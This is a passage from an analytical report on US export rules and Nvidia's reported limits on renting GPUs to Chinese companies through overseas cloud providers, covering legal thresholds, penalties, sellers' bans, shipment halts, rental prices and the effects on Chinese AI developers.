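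| 1,000 H100s | 60% | 9.5 million | No | No |
| 700 H100s | 100% | 11.1 million | No | No |

The provider with 10,000 H100s complies with Nvidia's reported cap but is at more than six times the legal threshold. The provider with 700 exceeds the cap because it rents every GPU to Chinese companies, yet it needs no licence under section 744.24. If it is in one of the five countries, though, its supplier will need a licence for any new chips.

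If a provider has fewer than about 1,550 H100s, Nvidia's cap is the stricter limit, because the provider reaches 49% before it reaches 12,000,000 TPP. Above that number, the law is stricter unless the provider has a licence. At 10,000 H100s in one data centre, Chinese companies can rent at most 7.6% of the total without a licence, and at 100,000 they can rent less than 1%. For B200s, the law becomes stricter at only about 680. Few viable neoclouds are that small, so the law is now the stricter limit for most providers.

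The cap can still matter to a large provider that gets a licence, or to one that spreads its Chinese customers over many unlinked sites. BIS might allow such a provider to rent 80% of its GPUs to Chinese companies, but Nvidia could still refuse to sell it more GPUs, because a licence doesn't oblige Nvidia to make a sale.

| | Nvidia's cap, as reported | Remote access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Nvidia | BIS issued it; the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it |
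| Form | Spoken instruction | Published regulation, open to comment until 19 January 2027 |
| Measure | Chinese companies' share of the provider's services, at most 49% | Computing power for companies from China and other listed countries; licence needed above 12,000,000 TPP |
| Scope | Nvidia's cloud partners, probably each company as a whole | Each data centre outside the United States, or each linked group of them |
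| Existing contracts | Exempt | Licence needed by 17 February 2027 |
| Penalty | Nvidia may refuse to sell more chips; no known case | Fines, prison for wilful violations, loss of access to American goods |
| Appeal | None known | Appeal to the Commerce Department; very limited review by courts |

The penalties in the right-hand column come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS can also, without proving intent, impose a civil penalty of up to roughly $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a $50 million server order, the maximum is $100 million. A company refused a licence usually has 45 days to appeal to the Commerce Department. A court challenge is unlikely to succeed, because the same law exempts most export control decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial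 review.

### Nvidia's warning to its customers

Nvidia was much more open about the law than about its own cap. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026), published the day after BIS released the rule, reported that the company had warned its customers they could be sued for serving Chinese clients.

A provider that breaks US export control law mainly risks a penalty from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and, in serious cases, prosecution. The government enforces this law, which doesn't let a competitor or member of the public sue a provider for renting GPUs to Tencent. But private suits could follow indirectly. A Chinese tenant might sue a provider that cut it off in the middle of a lease, and investors might sue one that had concealed how much of its income depended on a licence it didn't have.

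A neocloud that Nvidia has warned about the rule will find it hard to argue later that it didn't realise its Chinese leases were a problem. A record of such warnings would also help Nvidia show that it took its own duties seriously. The warning doesn't necessarily mean that Nvidia has replaced the cap with the legal threshold, so a provider that received it still has to ask its contact at Nvidia whether the 49% applies.

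### Whether earlier rentals were legal

The rule's new requirements apply from 19 November, but BIS also used it to make claims about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable assertions". The firm tells operators to reassess their enforcement risk, which suggests that the claims are unfavourable to them.

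The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) probably bases its case on a control from October 2023, which requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere in the world to a company with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. Most lawyers took this to cover buyers who receive the chips, such as a ByteDance subsidiary that builds its own data centre in Malaysia. In the new rule, BIS describes the old control as covering chips exported "for" such companies, and calls the new one "a logical extension of existing controls". If "for" includes companies that rent the chips, BIS could argue that a neocloud that ordered 5,000 GPUs to fill a contract with ByteDance had imported them for ByteDance, and that its supplier had needed a licence even before the new rule.

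Some rentals were already risky under any interpretation of the rules. In a May 2025 policy statement, BIS warned that suppliers might need a licence to sell chips to a foreign cloud provider if they knew that the provider would use the chips to train AI models for Chinese companies and that the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Very few commercial leases fit that description, or at least very few where anyone could prove what the supplier knew.

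BIS's own opinions of 2009 and 2014 contradict its position. Wiley concludes from them that US export controls did not bar data centres from providing remote access before this rule. An alert by the law firm Crowell, republished on Mondaq as *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*, describes the view that cloud computing power is not an export as nearly twenty years old. Providers built businesses on that view, and BIS did not publicly withdraw it.

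Congress seems to have understood the law the same way. When the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, Latham & Watkins, another law firm, wrote that the bill would give BIS authority over remote access and that many people saw a gap in its existing powers. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the new rule for closing "loopholes China has been exploiting for years" (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). A loophole is normally something the law allows. The 90-day period also suggests that the practice had been legal, because it would be strange to give providers three months to regularise something that had been illegal from the start.

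The bill is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because legislators often pass laws to confirm a power that an agency may already have. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a think tank that supports the bill, says that existing controls "do not clearly reach" rented computing power and that the bill would "clarify" BIS's authority, which is more careful wording than Latham & Watkins uses. The same doubt applies to the new rule, since a provider could argue that BIS has taken a power that Congress has not yet given it. BIS would answer that it is regulating the supply and use of chips, which the 2018 law plainly allows, and the limits on judicial review would make that answer hard to challenge.

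The lawyers have the better argument on ordinary rentals, where a provider offered GPUs to anyone and some customers were Chinese. BIS's case is stronger where a provider bought a cluster for one Chinese tenant, to that tenant's specifications and perhaps with the tenant's money. Several of the largest known leases may fit the second description. BIS generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so a provider that took delivery of such a cluster in late 2025 could face a claim until late 2030, even if it gets a licence now and even though Nvidia's cap has never applied to the lease.

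## Stricter sales conditions since the export rule, and their effects

In early November, a cloud provider ordering more Nvidia chips could still plan to rent nearly half of them to Chinese companies, where export law allowed. On 26 November, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that sellers of Nvidia chips had told neoclouds they would supply no GPUs if any of the capacity would go to Chinese firms. It is unclear how many sellers have said this. Nobody has published a notice or contract containing the condition, so the evidence for it is the same kind as the evidence for the cap, but comes from fewer people.

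### Who the sellers are

The "sellers" are most likely server makers, such as Dell and Supermicro, and the distributors that resell their machines, rather than Nvidia itself. Stan describes them as companies that sell Nvidia chips and says their condition goes further than Nvidia's own limit of half a customer's GPUs. The Korea Daily's *Nvidia AI chips* (2026) makes the same comparison. If CNBC's sources had meant Nvidia, both summaries would probably have said that Nvidia had tightened its cap.

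These companies have their own reason to refuse, because the remote access rule can make the supplier responsible for getting a licence. A server maker can't easily tell whether a neocloud's Chinese tenants will still be below the legal threshold in a year. If it refuses every order that involves a Chinese tenant, it loses some sales but doesn't have to make that judgment. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since the sellers' messages came after the rule, according to both summaries.

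Nvidia may still have asked for the ban. In the same week it reportedly told server makers to stop shipping to four countries, and they passed this on to their customers, so it can get them to turn buyers away. Nvidia did not immediately respond to CNBC. If Dell made the decision alone, a neocloud that has just lost an order can try another server maker, but if Nvidia made it, the others will probably refuse too.

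### Zero on top of 49%

The two summaries also differ on which leases to Chinese companies block a sale. In Stan's version, sellers refuse if a neocloud will rent any of the "resulting capacity" to Chinese companies, which covers only the GPUs in the order. In The Korea Daily's version, a neocloud can't buy chips if it leases any computing resources to Chinese businesses, which would include leases it signed years ago.

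Suppose a neocloud has 5,000 GPUs on a long lease to a Chinese company and orders 3,000 more for a German carmaker. It can buy them if Stan's account is right, but if The Korea Daily's is right, it can't buy anything until the Chinese lease ends. Stan's version seems more likely to be right because it is more specific and a seller's legal risk comes from the chips it is about to supply. But a nervous seller might well apply the broader version, so a provider has reason to ask which one applies before ordering.

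Nobody has reported that Nvidia withdrew the cap, so the sellers' ban seems to apply in addition to it. The cap has no effect on GPUs bought from a seller that applies the ban, because the Chinese share of them has to be zero anyway. It could still matter for GPUs that a provider already owns. If a European tenant leaves in January, the provider can sign a new lease on the same machines without buying anything. On Stan's reading, the ban doesn't affect that lease, but the cap does, and so does the export rule if the Chinese tenants' total is above the threshold. The cap could also matter to a provider that buys from Nvidia directly or from a seller without the ban.

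### The halt on shipments to four countries

Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), a Reuters summary of a Financial Times report from 26 November. Dell and Supermicro then told buyers in the four countries that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro did not immediately comment.

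The newspaper's three sources did not make clear whether the halt was permanent or would last only while Nvidia and its partners worked through the new licence requirements. EconoTimes' *Nvidia asks partners to hold server shipments to Southeast Asia* (2026) still described it as a hold on 28 November. No report of shipments resuming had appeared by early December.

A temporary halt seems more likely. Suppliers now need licences for most shipments to these countries. If they applied on the day the rule took effect, some might not hear back until mid-February, so a three-month pause would not indicate a permanent policy.

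Nvidia's halt differs from the rule in two ways. Brazil is on the government's list of countries that need licences, but not on Nvidia's reported list. The rule also exempts buyers with an American headquarters or parent, while the reports mention no exceptions to Nvidia's halt for buyers in the four countries. An American cloud company with a site in Malaysia may therefore be waiting for servers it could lawfully receive.

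Nvidia also had political reasons to be cautious. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned earlier in November over a scandal connected with Megaspeed, and the board had reinstated him only three days before the halt became public. A shipment turning up in Shanghai would have been especially embarrassing at that time.

The halt applies regardless of who the tenants are. Aolani could presumably still receive the GPUs meant for its site in the Philippines. If shipments to Malaysia don't resume by early 2027, when Aolani's next GPUs are due, ByteDance's share of Aolani's business will depend on where Aolani puts the machines as well as which customers it signs.

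### Finding tenants who aren't Chinese

Providers were complaining even before these measures. According to Sputnik, the Singapore company that feared for its business under the cap said providers would struggle to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States.

The company has an interest in making the cap sound unworkable, but economist Alicia Garcia Herrero's *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) describes a similar market, in which Chinese firms dominate the rental of computing power in South-East Asia. The region's data centres also depend more on tenants than American ones do, because companies built only 16% of the region's capacity for their own use, against 48% in the United States, according to figures from the bank Natixis in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026).

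For a provider in this position, the cap can limit Chinese customers to well under 49% of the new GPUs. Suppose the provider adds 10,000 B300s, Chinese companies would rent all of them, and other customers want only 3,000. If Nvidia counts only leased GPUs, the provider can rent just 2,882 to Chinese companies, and 4,118 stay idle. At the late-November rental price of $7.19 an hour, the idle GPUs would have earned about $259 million a year. Under the sellers' ban, all 7,000 GPUs without a non-Chinese tenant would stay idle, and the lost rent would rise to about $441 million a year.

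A provider would cut its price or look for customers further away before it left thousands of GPUs idle. Ronit Jain told The Business Times that Asia-Pacific neoclouds that sold to Tencent and other Chinese companies have excess capacity and are "trying to broker it into the US." Jain is the chief executive of Liquid Compute, a New York start-up that is building an exchange for computing capacity. He would not name the sellers or the buyers.

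This supports the Singapore company's complaint, since the providers are seeking customers in the United States rather than in neighbouring countries. But it also suggests that providers could comply by finding customers farther away. The cap as reported does not require the other 51% to come from the provider's own region, and a training run can use GPUs on the other side of the world. American customers may still hesitate over where their data is stored, or over using a provider that has just stopped receiving new chips.

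The Business Times reports that banks are also pressing clients for details of who uses their chips and for proof that they follow the new export rules. A provider may therefore have to show its lenders the same customer records it would need for Nvidia.

### Resold chips and falling rents

Some companies have decided to sell their chips instead of looking for new tenants. CNBC reported on 25 November that sellers were offering unusually large numbers of Nvidia GPUs, including thousands of B300s (Stan, 2026, *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). Two of CNBC's three sources attributed the surge directly to the remote access rule. One of them, Jack Duhamel, president of the AI hardware marketplace GPU Mart, said that one seller had told GPU Mart it was selling because of the rule. The two sources CNBC did not name said that the chips had been on their way to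 data centres that rent to Chinese companies.

The rule is a much better explanation for these sales than the cap. A provider could have obeyed the cap by keeping its chips and renting up to 49% of them to Chinese companies, and the cap exempted existing leases. Under the rule, a large data centre can rent only a few hundred GPUs to Chinese companies without a licence, and the rule took effect just before the chips went on sale. The thousands of B300s offered so far are far fewer than the 36,000 chips in ByteDance's agreement with Aolani alone, so most of the capacity that Chinese companies rent has not come up for sale.

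The cause of the fall in rental prices is less clear. On Liquid Compute's index, which draws on more than 200 data-centre companies, the price of a B300 fell about 7%, from $7.72 per GPU-hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. Jain blamed the new rule for the spare capacity in Asia, but also said that the price had been rising steadily from $4.55 a year earlier until it began to fall during October, weeks before BIS announced the rule.

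The cap might explain a little of the October fall, because Nvidia was already telling partners about it by then. But it lowers rents only if providers have GPUs that they can no longer offer to Chinese tenants and can't easily rent to anyone else. New supply could also have lowered rents. In November, news of the cap and news of the rule came 13 days apart. The rule took effect 16 days after the cap became public. Two index readings aren't enough to separate their effects, but the resale evidence suggests that the rule had the larger one.

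Even after the price fell, renting a B300 cost 58% more than a year earlier. That is hard to reconcile with a large surplus in Asia, unless Asian providers are still asking their old prices or the index mostly reflects other markets. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive during Huang's absence, said on 17 November that the company was still studying the controls and expected strong results because demand far exceeded supply. She had an incentive to reassure investors, and by the end of the month The Information was reporting a sudden surplus.

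### A chip that costs nearly five times as much in China

A set of B300 chips that costs about $600,000 abroad has sold for about $2.8 million in China. The calculations below assume the set has eight chips, because $600,000 is close to the price of a server with eight B300s. Sputnik calls it a rack-scale set, but one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks costs far more than that.

Both prices are from October, before the cap became public and BIS announced the rule. The gap therefore mostly reflects the older ban on selling these chips to China and the crackdown on smuggling. The cap may have added to it, but nobody has published a Chinese price from late November that would show the rule's effect.

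The first effect of the price gap is to encourage smuggling. Anyone who gets a server into China can make up to $2.2 million on it before paying middlemen, and Udinmwen links the price to buyers' willingness to take risks. The surplus abroad adds to the incentive. A thousand unsold B300s would fill 125 servers, worth about $275 million more in China than outside it. A vendor of Nvidia chips in Shenzhen's grey market told a reporter that Russians and Iranians also buy from him.

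The effect on rentals matters more for the cap. A Chinese developer that can't rent abroad under its own name can buy a smuggled server or rent through someone who hides its identity. A smuggled server priced at $2.8 million works out at about $13.30 per GPU-hour, before electricity, if it runs nonstop for three years. Hidden access to the same chip abroad would therefore be worth up to $6 an hour more than the market price of $7.19. On 1,000 GPUs, the provider and any intermediary could share up to about $54 million a year in extra revenue.

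Spread over five years, the smuggled server costs only about $8 per GPU-hour, and the most a developer would pay for secrecy drops to about $7 million a year per 1,000 GPUs. The temptation therefore depends heavily on how quickly the developer expects the chips to become outdated. Even the lower amount would be many times the cost of a shell company in Singapore.

The sellers' ban gives every provider with a Chinese tenant a reason to hide that tenant. Under the cap, a provider with a 30% Chinese share had nothing to conceal, and one with 55% had to disguise only a small part of its business. But a ban is much easier to check than a percentage, because a single Chinese lease on the new GPUs is a breach, whether the share is measured by revenue or by GPUs. Better location tracking could push some of the illicit trade from smuggling into disguised rentals, which tracking can't detect.

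### Delays for Chinese developers

The clearest forecast of the effect on Chinese AI concerns Moonshot, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It is unusually exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign providers. Its next model, Kimi K4, might not arrive until mid-2027, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026).

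Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete loss of access, which the cap alone would not cause. Under the cap, Moonshot could keep its current leases and sign new ones with any provider still below the 49% limit. It might have to pay more, or lose out to ByteDance and Tencent where Chinese companies were competing for space within the same provider's 49%. It would lose all access only if the export rule, refused licences and the sellers' ban applied together.

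Faisal also reports that Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. Z.AI then hoped to finish it by the end of the year, but the new restrictions could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule came too late in November to convincingly explain why Z.AI missed the original date, though it could explain the further delay.

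Besides restricted access to chips, Chinese AI companies face a crackdown by American developers on distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind competitors, and blames export controls, the distillation crackdown and the immaturity of Chinese chips and their software together. No one has estimated how much of that lag comes from lost rentals, let alone from the cap.

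The shortage of computing power also began before either measure. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions for Kimi K3 in July because demand exceeded its computing power, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). On 9 November, a week before BIS announced the rule, Downing wrote that both of China's sources of Nvidia computing, rentals abroad and cards that comply with the export controls, were running short. During November, DeepSeek cut off long conversations and set daily limits for people who don't pay, according to *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026). This shows that DeepSeek was short of capacity, but not that the new restrictions caused the shortage.

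### Beijing's threat of countermeasures

The Chinese government reacted much more strongly to the export rule than it had to the cap. On 17 November, a day after BIS announced the rule, the commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies. The ministry said it would take countermeasures if Washington insisted on "going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and promised "necessary measures" (蔺, *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*, 2026).

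Neither ministry specified the measures. The threat came days before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*), so it was probably meant in part as a bargaining position. Washington put the rule into effect two days later anyway.

Both statements were aimed at the US government, but companies that turn Chinese customers away could also become targets. The sellers' ban could expose server makers to this risk where it goes beyond US law. A server maker that refuses to supply a large cluster for ByteDance can say that US law requires a licence. But 50 GPUs are far below the threshold, so if it refuses a neocloud because a Chinese start-up wants that many, Chinese officials could treat the refusal as the company's own discrimination. Dell and Supermicro would have to weigh that against the risk of a US penalty.

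### Is 49% too generous or too strict?

People who want to slow Chinese AI have good reason to find the cap weak. The independent estimate from May 2026 implied that about 4 million H100-equivalents were outside the main American clouds. If Chinese companies rented 49% of those, they would have nearly 2 million, about twice the South China Morning Post's forecast for them for all of 2026. Some of the 4 million belong to companies that rent nothing out, so the true allowance would be smaller, but it would grow with every new data centre. On these figures, the cap would mainly make Chinese developers spread their leases over more providers. The Carnegie Endowment's view that rented capacity is enough to train frontier models is another reason to think the cap is weak.

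The US government evidently wanted something stricter. Its trade representative, Jamieson Greer, told CNBC that the Commerce Department had issued its rules "to close off indirect access". Garcia Herrero thinks the rule's threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

Nvidia argues the opposite, that American companies gain when the rest of the world, including China, builds on their chips. According to a Sputnik headline, Huang said in mid-October that Nvidia must work with Chinese AI companies. At about that time, its sales staff were reportedly telling partners to limit them. The Korea Daily notes that Nvidia has also reportedly warned that the Remote Access Security Act could expose it, its customers and its distributors to significant legal risks.

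How much American suppliers lose by turning away Chinese customers depends on whether others take their place. If Kress is right about demand, someone else will rent the GPUs that Tencent can't have, and Nvidia will lose little. If the surplus lasts, the losses will be larger, and the small Asian neoclouds will incur them before Nvidia does.

The argument about Chinese chipmakers concerns the longer term. If a set of B300s costs $2.8 million, a Chinese-made machine with half the computing power would be better value at any price below $1.4 million, leaving aside software and electricity. That gives Huawei, the leading Chinese AI chipmaker, a lot of room to set its prices, and every developer that moves to its chips has less reason to return to Nvidia's. But Chinese chipmakers had protected customers before Nvidia imposed any limits, because Beijing reserves state-funded data centres for domestic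 chips.

Moonshot's forecast of an extra half-year between models is the best evidence on how fast Chinese developers could switch from rented Nvidia chips to Chinese ones. If Moonshot could switch within a few months, it would have no reason to expect such a long delay. So for the next year or so, losing foreign rentals probably hurts Chinese developers more than it helps them by strengthening Chinese suppliers. A 49% cap hurts developers less and helps Chinese suppliers less, because developers keep most of their access to Nvidia's chips and have less reason to pay for a move to Huawei's.
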